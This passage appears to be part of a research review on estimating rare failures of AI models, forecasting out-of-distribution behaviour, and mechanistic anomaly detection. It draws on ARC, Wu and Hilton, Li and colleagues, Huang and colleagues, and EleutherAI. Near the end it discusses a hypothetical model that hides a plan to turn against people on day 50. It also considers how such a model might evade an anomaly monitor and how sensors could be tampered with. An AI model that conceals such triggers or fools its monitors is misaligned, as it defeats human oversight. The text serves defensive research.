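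Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge raised the network depth from 8 layers to 32, at a width of 256, and the total prizes to over $150,000 (AIcrowd, *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*, 2026). This is a hard test for ARC's own algorithms, which do worse as depth increases. One entry, described in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026), used the same set of carefully spaced input points for every network. It scored 4.2 times better than the sampling reference on 50 public test networks. Part of this gain came from using less than the full budget, and the error alone was about 2.7 times lower.

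In Phase 2, with networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) reports an error 24.85% below the baseline. That entry combines an estimate from passing covariances through the layers, weighted 75%, with one from sampling, weighted 25%. These are contestants' own reports on public test networks, and the final ranking may differ. Still, both entries run the networks on chosen or random inputs, so they don't support the organisers' expectation that purely mechanistic methods will win.

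### Rare outputs of language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested several methods for estimating how likely a small trained language model is to choose a particular next token (a word or piece of a word). The models had one, two or four layers, and the tokens of each input were drawn independently from a simple distribution, such as common English words. Wu and Hilton first ran each model on 2³² inputs, about 4.3 billion, to measure the true probabilities. They then picked tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each method only 2¹⁶ runs of the model, about 65,000.

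Two of the methods use importance sampling, which means searching for inputs that cause the rare output and correcting the estimate for the search. Suppose a model produces a certain word only when its input contains a code that appears in one input in a million. Someone who finds the code can put it in half of the test inputs and count each appearance of the word as 1/500,000 of an appearance. After a few hundred runs, the average is about one in a million. In general, if p(x) is the normal probability of input x and q(x) is its probability in the search, each appearance counts as p(x)/q(x).

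The other methods extrapolate from activations. The better one records the model's final activation on each sampled input and splits it into two uncorrelated parts. It treats the parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,000 real activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these artificial activations that would produce the target token. The method is not fully mechanistic by Winer's standard, because it assumes that unseen activations consist of the same parts as observed ones.

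Importance sampling did best, followed by extrapolating from activations, which also beat ordinary sampling. The simplest method, which fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score, was barely better than guessing the same number every time.

However, that ranking depends on how one scores the estimates. The original loss was infinite for an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison on the same models without this adjustment. Importance sampling often found no input that produced the rarest tokens, so it gave an estimate of zero. The activation method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens.

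Parulekar and Liu added a method that reaches a rare event in stages. If half of the samples pass each stage, thirty stages correspond to a probability of about one in a billion. They applied this method to activations, moving the samples towards those that produce the target token. Its estimates were closer to the truth on average but more scattered, and some were far too low because the distribution fitted to the activations was wrong in the tails. It usually did best when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted much more, the older activation method did better because its errors were mostly overestimates.

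The main weakness of importance sampling is that someone has to find a failure first, and missing one can lead to a false zero, the worst error for safety. Wu and Hilton mention a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. No feasible search would find an input that gives a particular output, but treating the outputs as random gives that output's probability. Real models might have failures that are similarly hard to find. None of the methods tested used an explanation of what the model had learned, so the results show how well a good search can do but leave open how well explanations could do. The experiments also covered only single tokens, whereas the failures people worry about usually involve long answers or many actions.

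### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

Developers can also extrapolate from risks they have already measured. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from the fact that a language model's answers are partly random, so a prompt that it refuses nearly every time may still get a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. They call the chance of a harmful answer the prompt's elicitation probability, which is much more informative than the result of a single attempt.

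Jones and colleagues found that the highest elicitation probability among n prompts tends to grow predictably with n. Suppose this probability is 10⁻⁸ among 100 prompts and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. The exponent has halved, and if it halves again with each tenfold increase, the riskiest of 10,000 prompts will have a probability of 10⁻², and the riskiest of 100,000 a probability of 10⁻¹. In symbols, −log p falls as a power of n, where p is the highest probability. They fit this curve to the ten riskiest prompts in the test set and extend it to larger n.

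In tests on Claude models from 2024, the method used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000. For requests about dangerous chemicals and biological substances, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. Across a wider range of settings, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts. The largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many prompts as the test set.

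The method assumes that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study distribution shift or attackers who adapt to the model. The method also assumes that the curve keeps its shape beyond the data. If one prompt in ten million contains a trigger phrase that causes a failure, the ten riskiest of a thousand ordinary prompts contain no information about that failure. In principle, a mechanistic estimate could detect the phrase's effect from the weights, but at present only the forecasts work on real language models.

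### Where the input distribution comes from

The experiments on random networks used a formula for the inputs, but nobody has a formula for what people will type into a chatbot. Winer accepts that there is no way to deduce how often they will ask for help with homework or relationships, so he would learn this from samples. He would still not trust samples of the model's behaviour, because training has optimised the model to look good, and possibly to fool people, whereas nothing has optimised nature in this way.

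Combining the two kinds of knowledge can make it possible to estimate failure rates too low to measure by testing. Suppose each input is a single number from a normal distribution with variance 1 and an unknown mean, and the weights show that the model fails whenever the number exceeds 5. If the mean is really 0, the model fails on one input in 3.5 million, so running it on 10,000 recorded inputs would almost certainly produce no failures. But the same 10,000 inputs are enough to estimate the mean to within about 0.01, and therefore the failure rate to within about 5%.

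Winer's argument is convincing about deception, since patients' lungs don't change in order to pass a test of an X-ray model. But data can still mislead if rare inputs are missing from the sample. Suppose one number in 10,000 comes from a faulty sensor whose readings have a standard deviation of 10. The model then fails about a hundred times as often, yet the 10,000 records would contain only about one faulty reading, which might look ordinary. The calculation is only as accurate as its assumption that the inputs are normally distributed, and rare failures depend most on the tails of the distribution, where samples contain the least data.

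Attackers also search for prompts that cause failures, and an AI agent's inputs include the results of its own actions. Winer suggests that for complicated data one could learn a generative model, a network that produces artificial examples. This network is less likely to be deceptive, because its training rewards resemblance to the data, but it may still get rare inputs wrong. Winer says ARC has spent very little time on these problems.

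Wu and Hilton propose using an input distribution so broad that it gives every possible input some probability, which avoids the need for an accurate one. If no input is more than a million times as common in use as in the broad distribution, a failure rate of 10⁻¹⁵ on that distribution guarantees a rate of at most 10⁻⁹ in use. Sampling could not measure a rate as low as 10⁻¹⁵, but a mechanistic estimate might.

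For text, the factor would be far larger than a million. If each word is chosen at random from 50,000, a particular 20-word request has a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁴. Accidental failures on meaningless text would then hide the ones that matter, unless the definition of a failure were so strict that the model never met it by accident.

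## Do explanations from familiar inputs predict behaviour on unfamiliar ones?

Researchers may be able to predict which rule a model will follow on a new kind of input even if they can't calculate how often it will fail. McCoy and colleagues' BERT models agreed on ordinary sentences but followed different rules on unusual ones. Researchers have since tested whether they can tell such models apart by how they process familiar inputs, before trying them on unfamiliar ones.

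### Two rules for brackets

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets as TRUE or FALSE. Let o(j) be the number of opening brackets among the first j symbols of a string, and c(j) the number of closing ones. Two rules fit the training data:

- The counting rule returns TRUE if the whole string has equal numbers of both, o(n) = c(n).
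- The nesting rule returns TRUE if, in addition, o(j) ≥ c(j) at every position j, so that no bracket closes before one has opened.

Every training string satisfied both conditions, like (()), or neither, like)). The rules disagree on strings such as)(().

| Symbol | ( | ) | ) | ( | ( | ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o(j) − c(j) | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

This string has three brackets of each kind, so the counting rule returns TRUE. But the third symbol closes a bracket that was never opened, so the nesting rule returns FALSE.

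The networks had one to three layers and between 53,000 and 153,000 weights. They also differed in number of attention heads, random seed and weight decay, a training setting that pushes weights towards zero. Each correctly classified at least 99% of new strings of the familiar kind. Li and colleagues then tested the networks on 1,000 strings that the counting rule accepts and the nesting rule rejects.

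Sixty-six of the networks accepted every new string, and 61 of these had only one layer. Another 28, all with two or three layers, rejected at least 90% of the new strings, though only three networks rejected every one. Even among networks with the same settings, changing just the initial weights or the order of the training data sometimes changed the share of rejected strings by more than 90 percentage points.

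The researchers also found a third cluster, which they had not expected, of 18 one-layer networks that answered TRUE whenever a new string began with an opening bracket. These networks rejected the roughly 55% of new strings that began with a closing bracket. On familiar strings, this shortcut would be right only about 75% of the time, so the networks must have been doing something else there. Li and colleagues suggest that the shortcut is left over from early training, and that the networks learned to suppress it on familiar strings but not on new ones. All 18 networks had trained without weight decay, which tends to remove parts of a network that are no longer useful.

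### Predicting the rule from attention

Using only familiar strings, Li and colleagues examined the attention weights at the end of each string, where the network produces its answer. They call a position a violation if more brackets have closed than opened by that point.

They looked for heads that give every violation a weight above some threshold and every other position a weight below it, or the reverse. If a head did this on at least 80% of the strings that contained both kinds of position, they classed it as hierarchical. The counting rule doesn't depend on where violations occur, so a head that distinguishes them from other positions suggests that the network follows the nesting rule.

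Hierarchical heads came in two main types. A violation-detecting head always gives more weight to violations. A sign-matching head does so only if the last symbol is itself a violation, and otherwise gives more weight to the other positions. In `))`, both symbols are violations, so a sign-matching head attends to both. In `)(((`, only the first symbol is a violation, so a sign-matching head attends to the other three. Most networks with hierarchical heads had only the sign-matching type.

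Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected more than half of the new strings. However, 32% of the networks that rejected more than half had no such head, so the absence of a hierarchical head is a much weaker predictor of a network's behaviour than its presence.

Li and colleagues also tested forecasts on networks they had set aside. They scored the forecasts by AUC, which here is the probability that a random network from the nesting cluster gets a higher score than a random network from outside it. In one test, they fitted the forecasts to 150 networks chosen at random and applied them to the other 120. In the other, they held out all networks with a particular combination of depth and weight decay.

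| Information used for the forecast | Random networks held out | Whole settings held out |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the network has a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, number of heads and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

In the first test, knowing a network's training settings was more useful than looking inside it, partly because one-layer networks never learned the nesting rule, so depth alone determined the outcome in a third of the cases. But the settings were almost useless for combinations that were not used to build the forecast, whereas attention still gave some information. The five general statistics, such as how much attention falls on the last tenth of the string, did slightly better than the hierarchical heads even though they aren't based on nesting. Some of the predictive power therefore doesn't depend on an explanation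 that people can understand.

### A pattern that works against its rule

Li and colleagues then ablated the attention patterns by forcing every head to spread its attention equally over all earlier symbols. Networks with violation-detecting heads then rejected fewer new strings, as we would expect if those heads helped carry out the nesting rule. But networks with sign-matching heads rejected more, so the sign-matching pattern seems to interfere with the nesting rule even though the two are correlated. Ablating one head at a time had weaker effects in the same directions.

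For this comparison, however, the researchers sorted heads by their behaviour on the new strings. When they sorted them by behaviour on familiar strings, as a forecaster would have to, ablation tended to lower the rejection rate for both types of head. So the heads a forecaster could have used did not, on the whole, work against the rule they predicted.

The two ways of sorting differ partly because heads can change their behaviour. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to favouring violations on the new ones. None of the new strings ends in a violation, so the description "sign-matching" gives the wrong prediction for these heads. Friedman and colleagues' simplified models similarly matched the original less well on unfamiliar inputs. Here, the prediction about the whole network was often right even when the description of the head was wrong.

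Ablation on familiar strings would not have revealed how much attention matters on new ones. Removing all the attention patterns reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, perhaps because equal attention to every symbol is enough for counting. An average over all the symbols shows whether half of them are opening brackets. The effects of ablation on familiar and new strings correlated at just 0.24. Li and colleagues suspect that networks contain backup circuits that make up for the loss on familiar strings but become unreliable on others. They conclude that an ablation with no effect is weak evidence against a proposed mechanism.

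### Forming questions

Li and colleagues repeated the study with 79 language models, each with about 19 million weights, that turned English statements into questions. For "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", moving the first auxiliary verb to the front and moving the main clause's auxiliary give the same correct question, because "does" is both. The two rules give different questions for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". Moving the first auxiliary produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?", while moving the main clause's auxiliary produces the correct "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?"

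All 79 models were perfect on familiar sentences and differed essentially only in their random seed, so their training settings could not have predicted how they would treat new sentences. Li and colleagues looked for an attention head in the first three layers that put more than 20% of its attention on the main clause's auxiliary in at least 80% of familiar sentences. Of the 59 models with such a head, 76% favoured the main-clause rule on new sentences. Their figures imply that about 40% of the 20 models without one did. The AUC on held-out models was 0.76.

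The head is therefore a useful but unreliable clue. Ablating these heads changed the results on new sentences by less than one percentage point on average and left accuracy on familiar sentences perfect. The heads may play no part in carrying out the rule, or other parts of the network may be able to replace them.

### Checking whether a familiar mechanism is still working

Li and colleagues compared many networks. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, instead tried to predict which of a single model's answers would be correct. They mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model with eight billion weights that Meta released in 2024, and gave it five tasks:

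- Name the person who appears only once in a short story.
- Judge whether a price lies within a given range.
- Name the country a city is in.
- Answer multiple-choice exam questions.
- Obey an instruction to reveal nothing about the Harry Potter books.

For each task, earlier research had proposed a simple algorithm with a variable that the model computes on the way to its answer. In the task with names, this variable is the position of the right name, first or second. For the exam questions, researchers understood only how the model chooses among the options, not how it works out the answers.

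Huang and colleagues' main method, counterfactual simulation, uses the interchange interventions described earlier:

1. Using familiar prompts, find the part of the model's activations that stores the variable.
2. Run the model on a new prompt and copy the activations from that part.
3. Paste them into runs on several familiar prompts that the model answers correctly.
4. Record how often the answers change as the algorithm predicts.

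Suppose the new prompt is "Li Bai and Du Fu were working at the school. Du Fu decided to give a book to". The right answer is Li Bai, so the variable should be "first". A familiar prompt might mention Anna and then Tom, where the right answer is Tom. If we paste in the value from the new prompt, the answer should change to Anna. If such swaps often fail, the model probably hasn't processed the new prompt in its usual way, and its answer is less likely to be right.

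A second method, value probing, trains a classifier on familiar prompts to read the variable's value from the same activations. It treats low classifier confidence on a new prompt as a sign that the model's answer is wrong. It takes less computation than the first method because it doesn't require running the model again on familiar prompts.

The researchers measured success by AUC-ROC (AUC for short), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one.

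Huang and colleagues changed each task's prompts in two ways that left the task the same but made the model less accurate. Counterfactual simulation gave the best predictions in eight of these ten settings and improved the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. Value probing usually did worse. With Chinese names, for example, its AUC-ROC was only 0.611.

Both methods need the new input itself, unlike Li and colleagues' forecasts. They can flag an answer as doubtful when nobody knows the right one, but they can't predict which future prompts the model will answer wrongly. The test sets also contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so the results don't show how often the model fails in use. AUC-ROC measures only how well a method ranks right answers above wrong ones. To accept or reject answers, someone has to choose a threshold, which may stop working when the inputs change,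 as it did for the edema classifier at Stanford.

### Probes and features that failed

One of the earlier methods was a probe, a simple classifier trained to read information from a model's activations. Huang and colleagues trained probes on familiar prompts to predict from the activations at the prompt's last token whether an answer would be right. The table gives AUC-ROC for one change to each task. For confidence, which uses the probabilities the model assigns to its own words, the table shows the best of several versions.

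| Task | Change to the prompt | Probe before the change | Probe after | Confidence after | Counterfactual simulation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price range | A different currency sign | 0.955 | 0.627 | 0.631 | 0.856 |
| Names | Chinese names | 0.822 | 0.607 | 0.767 | 0.997 |
| Countries | Example cities all from one country | 0.895 | 0.858 | 0.739 | 0.931 |
| Exam questions | An extra, misleading option | 0.804 | 0.694 | 0.770 | 0.810 |
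| Harry Potter | A reworded request | 0.940 | 0.648 | 0.739 | 0.772 |

The probe was excellent on familiar prices but only a little better than chance when the currency sign changed, even though the sign doesn't affect whether a number lies within a range. When the researchers reworded the task with names, the probe's AUC-ROC fell to 0.444, meaning it ranked wrong answers above right ones more often than not. A probe that is accurate on familiar inputs can therefore be misleading on others, and its original test results give no sign of this.

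Features from sparse autoencoders can fail in a similar way. Lee and colleagues describe a 2024 case study by Kissane and colleagues in which a feature connected with refusing harmful requests could be identified from chat data but did not carry over to ordinary web text. They also report that steering a model with such features works on some inputs but fails or has side effects on others.

Good descriptions of features don't remove this problem. Researchers often judge a description by whether it predicts when the feature will be active on new text of the same kind. Joshi and colleagues say that descriptions can score well on this test even when the structure they describe is random. They also cite circuits that proved brittle when the inputs changed, even though ablating them had suppressed a behaviour on the test set.

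### Comparing circuits between domains

In *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast how accurate image classifiers would be in a new domain before any inputs from it were available. They used photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object. They reasoned that a robust classifier should use much the same circuit to recognise dogs in photographs as in paintings, and a different circuit to recognise horses.

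They extract a circuit for each kind of object in each domain and measure how similar the circuits are as graphs, for example by counting the small branching patterns that they share. For c kinds of object, let Sᵢⱼ be the similarity between the circuit for object i in one domain and the circuit for object j in another. The Circuit Alignment Score is

CAS = (1/c) · Σᵢ Sᵢᵢ − (1/(c(c − 1))) · Σ_{i≠j} Sᵢⱼ,

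the average similarity for the same object minus the average similarity for different objects. Suppose there are only dogs and horses. If the dog circuits have a similarity of 0.8 across domains, the horse circuits 0.6, and the two mixed pairs 0.3 and 0.1, the score is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5.

Banerjee and colleagues compared 48 classifiers, which combined four network designs, four training methods and three ways of limiting overfitting. They trained each on three domains, calculated its score from those three, and tested its accuracy on the fourth. The Spearman rank correlation between score and accuracy, which is 1 if both put the classifiers in the same order, averaged 0.88 over the four choices of test domain. The best measure that compared activations instead of circuits reached 0.58.

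Accuracy on held-out images from the three training domains is a more demanding comparison, and it requires no analysis of the network. Its rank correlation was 0.73. With cartoons as the new domain, finding the best classifier would have required testing the top five by circuit score, or the top seven by held-out accuracy. The circuits therefore add information, but much less than the figure of 0.58 would suggest. Another circuit-based method reached 0.98 for one network design, but it used images from the new domain and validation data for calibration.

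Banerjee and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the probability that the score ranks two classifiers in the wrong order. Let m be the average difference between the two classifiers' scores over all domains, and σ² the variance of that difference from one domain to another. If the scores come from M randomly chosen domains, the probability is at most σ²/(M · m²). When σ equals m and M is 3, the bound is one in three.

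The theorem concerns only the order of the scores. To connect it to accuracy, Banerjee and colleagues assume, without proof, that if one classifier is more accurate than another on average over all domains, it also has a higher average score. They argue that a perfectly accurate classifier must keep its circuits similar across domains if the domains share some inputs, but this argument doesn't apply to the order of two imperfect classifiers. In their data, the assumption holds only approximately, with rank correlations between 0.77 and 0.93 across three image collections.

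A high score also doesn't guarantee high accuracy. Suppose the giraffes in the photographs, paintings and cartoons all stand on green grass, while the sketches have white backgrounds. A classifier that recognises giraffes by the colour green could use the same circuit for them in all three training domains, and different circuits for other objects. It would score highly but fail on the sketches. The wristband in the hospital example was also a consistent cue when nurses at both hospitals used it in the same way.

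Banerjee and colleagues forecast accuracy on sketches without using any data from that domain. But they also describe the method as a forecast from the weights alone, which is misleading because extracting the circuits requires images from several other domains. With images from only one domain, the rank correlation fell to between about 0.4 and 0.5. For networks without attention heads, the circuits also included only units in small modules added to a pretrained network, so they left out most of the computation.

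The theorem also assumes that the sampled domains and the new one are drawn independently from the same distribution. This resembles exchangeability, but for whole domains instead of single inputs, and a benchmark provides only three to five domains. In the experiments, the classifier had also been trained on the sampled domains, so its circuits may agree better there than they would elsewhere.

The 48 classifiers differed a lot in how they were trained. Those trained with a method designed to find invariant relations tended to have higher scores and higher accuracy than those trained in the ordinary way. Banerjee and colleagues expect their score to need many more domains to separate two classifiers that differ only in their initial weights. An explanation would be most useful in those cases, because nobody can tell such classifiers apart from how they were trained.

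### Must an explanation be causally correct to predict?

Li and colleagues argue that an explanation can be useful for prediction even if it is wrong about what causes the behaviour. They compare their work to genetic studies that linked red hair to differences in painkiller tolerance without testing whether one causes the other. Experiments that change one thing at a time can also mislead. Editing a gene, for example, can activate a tumour-suppressing protein, so the surviving cells tend to be those in which that protein is defective. Ablating part of a network might likewise disturb other parts. Li and colleagues call their position instrumentalist, after the view in the philosophy of science that theories are tools for predicting observations and need not describe what really exists.

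The opposing argument is that correlations are likely to break when inputs change. Joshi and colleagues point out that activations can predict refusal only because something represented in an earlier layer affects both. Suppose every harmful request in a dataset contains violent words. An activation that registers only those words will predict refusals until someone makes a harmful request in polite language. Huang and colleagues similarly argue that only features the model uses to produce its answers can reliably predict its behaviour.

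In a fairly direct test of this, they trained the same kind of probe at the last token of the prompt and at the location of the causal variable. In the tasks with prices, names and countries, the probe at the causal location did better after all six changes to the prompt, by 0.11 on average. In the other two tasks, the causal variable was at the last token, so the results were about the same.

However, causally relevant activations didn't always predict correctness well. At the causal location, the score of the probe for names fell from 0.914 to 0.665 when the researchers reworded the task. A probe that used only activations outside the causal variable did better on the reworded task, at 0.749. Some activations in early layers also had strong causal effects but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it answers correctly.

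The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they rely on different things staying the same. Li and colleagues measured attention on familiar strings and used it to predict a rule that the network had already learned, so the new strings could not affect the measurement. Their prediction depends on a relation between attention heads and rules across networks, so it could fail for networks trained differently. Huang and colleagues measured activations on the changed prompts themselves, so changing the prompts could directly affect their predictor.

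A barometer predicts storms well although it doesn't cause them, because falling air pressure affects both. It misleads when someone carries it up a mountain, because the pressure then falls for another reason. Whether we can rely on a correlation depends on which changes we expect, and knowing the causes helps us work out which changes would break it.

The experiments show that part of a model can help predict a behaviour even if removing that part doesn't weaken the behaviour. In the question-forming models, the presence of the heads was informative even though ablating them changed almost nothing. The heads may still have a causal role, since Li and colleagues themselves argue that an ablation without effect is weak evidence against one. The correlation of 0.24 also shows that causal tests on familiar inputs can be a poor guide to what matters on new ones.

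It is still unclear which kind of evidence would be more reliable for a single large model. A correlation between heads and rules can only be measured across many networks, and the developers of a large model usually have only one version of it. They could measure the correlation in smaller networks, but would then have to assume that it holds for the large one. With a causal account of the large model itself, they would instead have to assume that the same mechanism will operate on the new inputs.

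### Known rules, many models and no bounds

In the studies of brackets and questions, the researchers designed the data to fit two rules and looked for signs of one of them. With a real model, they would first have to think of the rule. Even with brackets, 18 of the 90 one-layer networks followed a shortcut that was neither of the expected rules. None of the 18 had a hierarchical head, so someone choosing between the two rules would have predicted counting and been wrong about more than half of the new strings.

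Huang and colleagues also relied on algorithms that earlier researchers had found. On familiar exam questions, where they knew only how the model chooses an option, counterfactual simulation had an AUC-ROC of 0.785, slightly below the 0.810 for the model's own confidence.

The models were also small, or the method needed many of them. Li and colleagues trained populations of networks and expect the analysis to be harder in larger models, where individual attention heads matter less. Huang and colleagues tested counterfactual simulation on models with up to 13 billion weights, but skipped it for a 70-billion-weight model because of the computation required. None of these experiments involved a leading language model or the long tasks that AI agents now carry out.

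All the forecasts are also correlations with no bound on the error. A hierarchical head correctly predicted rejection of most new strings in 96% of cases, so the prediction was wrong for one network in 25. Even a correct forecast of the rule does not give the failure rate, because a network could accept one in ten of the badly nested strings and still belong clearly to the nesting cluster. A ranking gives even less information about how often a model fails. The configuration that Banerjee and colleagues correctly identified as the best of their 48 still misclassified more than a tenth of the images from the new domain.

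## Can each new input be checked against the explanation?

Checking a model at the time of use is easier than forecasting its behaviour on unseen inputs, because the input and the model's activations on it are available. If researchers can explain why a model behaves well on familiar inputs, they could test whether the explanation still applies to each new one, and hold back the output if it doesn't. Huang and colleagues' counterfactual simulation does this for tasks where researchers already know the algorithm.

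### Unusual inputs and unusual processing

The more common check is out-of-distribution detection, which tries to recognise inputs from a different distribution than the training data so that the model can decline to answer. Many detectors measure how far a new input's activations are from those on training inputs, or how confident the model is. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) objects that neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution. For example, a network that has learned to tell cats from dogs may compute nothing that separates a fox from a dog.

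Even a perfect detector of unusual inputs would not show whether the model processes an input in the usual way. In an interview on Daniel Filan's AI safety podcast, Mark Xu of ARC discussed a model that has learned to add. If a user enters larger numbers than any in training, the input is unusual, but the model may still add them with the same algorithm. They also discussed a model that checks the date before every answer and plans to turn against people on day 50. If training ended on day 40, a routine request on day 50 looks like earlier ones except for the date, yet the model handles it in a new way.

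### When is out-of-distribution detection possible?

A detector usually learns from familiar examples alone. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proved that no method can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs well this way for every possible pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions. If the two distributions overlap, some inputs could come from either, so any rule makes mistakes. How much each kind of mistake matters depends on how common unfamiliar inputs will be, which can't be learned from the familiar examples.

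Detecting unfamiliar inputs can be impossible even when they don't overlap with familiar ones, because an unfamiliar input could lie arbitrarily close to a familiar example, however many examples the detector has seen. But *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) proves that a fixed gap between the two kinds of input is enough to make detection possible.

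Suppose each input is a single number, and every unfamiliar input is more than 0.5 away from every familiar one. The detector can accept everything within 0.5 of a familiar example and reject the rest. It then never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it wrongly rejects fewer familiar ones as examples accumulate. If all familiar inputs lie between 0 and 10, we can divide that range into 20 intervals of length 0.5, and one example covers its whole interval. We can therefore calculate in advance how many examples will bring the error below any chosen level. If the range has no known limit, the error still eventually falls below that level, but we can't calculate in advance how many examples this will take. If each input consists of 100 such numbers, the same division produces 20¹⁰⁰ cells.

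The same limits apply to detectors that look for unusual activations, because they also learn only from normal examples. They need a measurement that differs by at least some minimum amount between normal and abnormal processing. An explanation of the model might supply that measurement.

### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Mechanistic anomaly detection starts with an explanation of why a model shows some behaviour on trusted inputs. It then flags a new input if the behaviour occurs there but the explanation doesn't account for it. Christiano described this idea in 2022, based on joint work with Xu, in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of extracting information that a model holds internally.)

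Christiano's example is a model that predicts what cameras in a vault will show. On trusted inputs, it predicts pictures of a diamond because the diamond is there and light keeps reflecting off the same arrangement of atoms. On a new input, a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The predicted pictures look the same, but light now reflects off a different arrangement of atoms, so the explanation no longer applies.

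As *Heuristic Arguments* (Neyman, 2023) describes the method, researchers first find features of the activations that explain why the model does well on trusted inputs. They then use only those features to predict how well it will do on the new input. They flag the input if the model does well on it but this prediction doesn't account for it. An ordinary search for outliers among the activations would treat every direction as equally important, even those that hardly affect the output.

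The trusted cases may accidentally include a few bad ones, which the explanation would then cover too. Christiano therefore assumes that bad reasons account for at most a small share ε of the trusted cases. The method flags a new case if some set of reasons covers at least 1 − ε of the trusted cases but not the new one. The table uses invented shares and ε = 0.1%, so a set must cover at least 99.9% of the trusted cases.

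| Why the diamond appears safe | Share of trusted cases | Share covered without this reason | Flag a new case with this reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 95% | 5% | No |
| Guards stop a thief | 4.99% | 95.01% | No |
| Someone tampers with the cameras | 0.01% | 99.99% | Yes |

If guards had stopped a thief in only 0.01% of the trusted cases, the method would have flagged their success too. This is a serious problem, because people want AI systems to find new ways of protecting things. Christiano suggests adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. When guards succeed, the camera and the plate both give normal readings because the diamond is still there, whereas a robber has to fool each sensor separately. A method that looked for a common cause might accept a new defence and still flag tampering, but ARC set this idea aside until it had a better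 account of explanations.

It is also unclear how detailed the explanation should be. For the model with the date check, Xu would want the explanation to include the fact that the date was below 50 on every trusted input. That stops being true on day 50, so the method raises an alarm. But with too much detail, the method would treat every new situation as an anomaly. If the model had only seen dates before 2024, for example, the same rule would raise an alarm on New Year's Day. Filan worried instead that the explanation could be so general that a model waiting for its chance to take over would count as reasoning in the same way every day, and the method would never raise an alarm. Xu accepted this as a valid objection.

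### Tests on models with two ways of answering

Researchers have tested simpler detectors on models they trained to use two mechanisms. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Alex Mallen and colleagues trained language models to answer correctly when a prompt contained the name Alice and to use a faulty rule when it contained the name Bob. They fitted a detector to easy Alice prompts, which served as examples of normal behaviour, then tested whether it could distinguish hard Bob prompts from hard Alice prompts. EleutherAI, the research group behind the study, reports an average AUC of 0.95. However, a detector could succeed just by responding to the name.

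*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for “Quirky” Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) made the task harder by using 16 names for each way of answering. The trusted prompts contained four of the Alice-like names, and the test prompts contained others. The table shows the best detector's AUC on four tasks for two models, one with seven billion weights and one with eight billion.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
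|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.987 | 0.581 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.760 | 0.741 |
| Science questions | 0.642 | Model did not learn the faulty rule |

These figures are optimistic, because someone without labelled anomalies wouldn't know which detector was best. Averaged over all detectors, the AUC for sentiment was about 0.5 on both models, no better than chance. No detector worked for every model and task.

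The science questions show how a change in the inputs can affect a detector. The correct answer was "true" for more than 99% of the easy trusted questions and "false" for more than 99% of the hard test questions. Even a model answering the test questions normally may therefore have activations unlike those in the trusted set.

One encouraging result came from a detector that compared Mistral's activations with the most similar trusted ones. Its AUC was 0.841 on questions where the faulty rule gives the right answer, and 0.807 where it doesn't. The detector could therefore detect the faulty rule even when the answer was right, which is impossible by checking the answer alone. Johnston and colleagues think such detectors may be useful when little is at stake, but that high-stakes uses probably require better detectors and tests.

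EleutherAI also tried to detect adversarial images, which someone has altered slightly to fool a classifier. A detector based on activations reached an AUC of about 0.8 for a standard classifier, but did no better than chance for a classifier that was robust to such images.

### Changing the weights

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that sparse autoencoders and similar methods identify active features, but the mechanisms are in the weights. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, therefore make many small random changes to the weights and record how the loss on each input responds. If two inputs depend on the same mechanism, their losses should rise and fall together. Nobody knows the right answer for a new input, so they calculate its loss as if the answer the model gave before the changes were correct.

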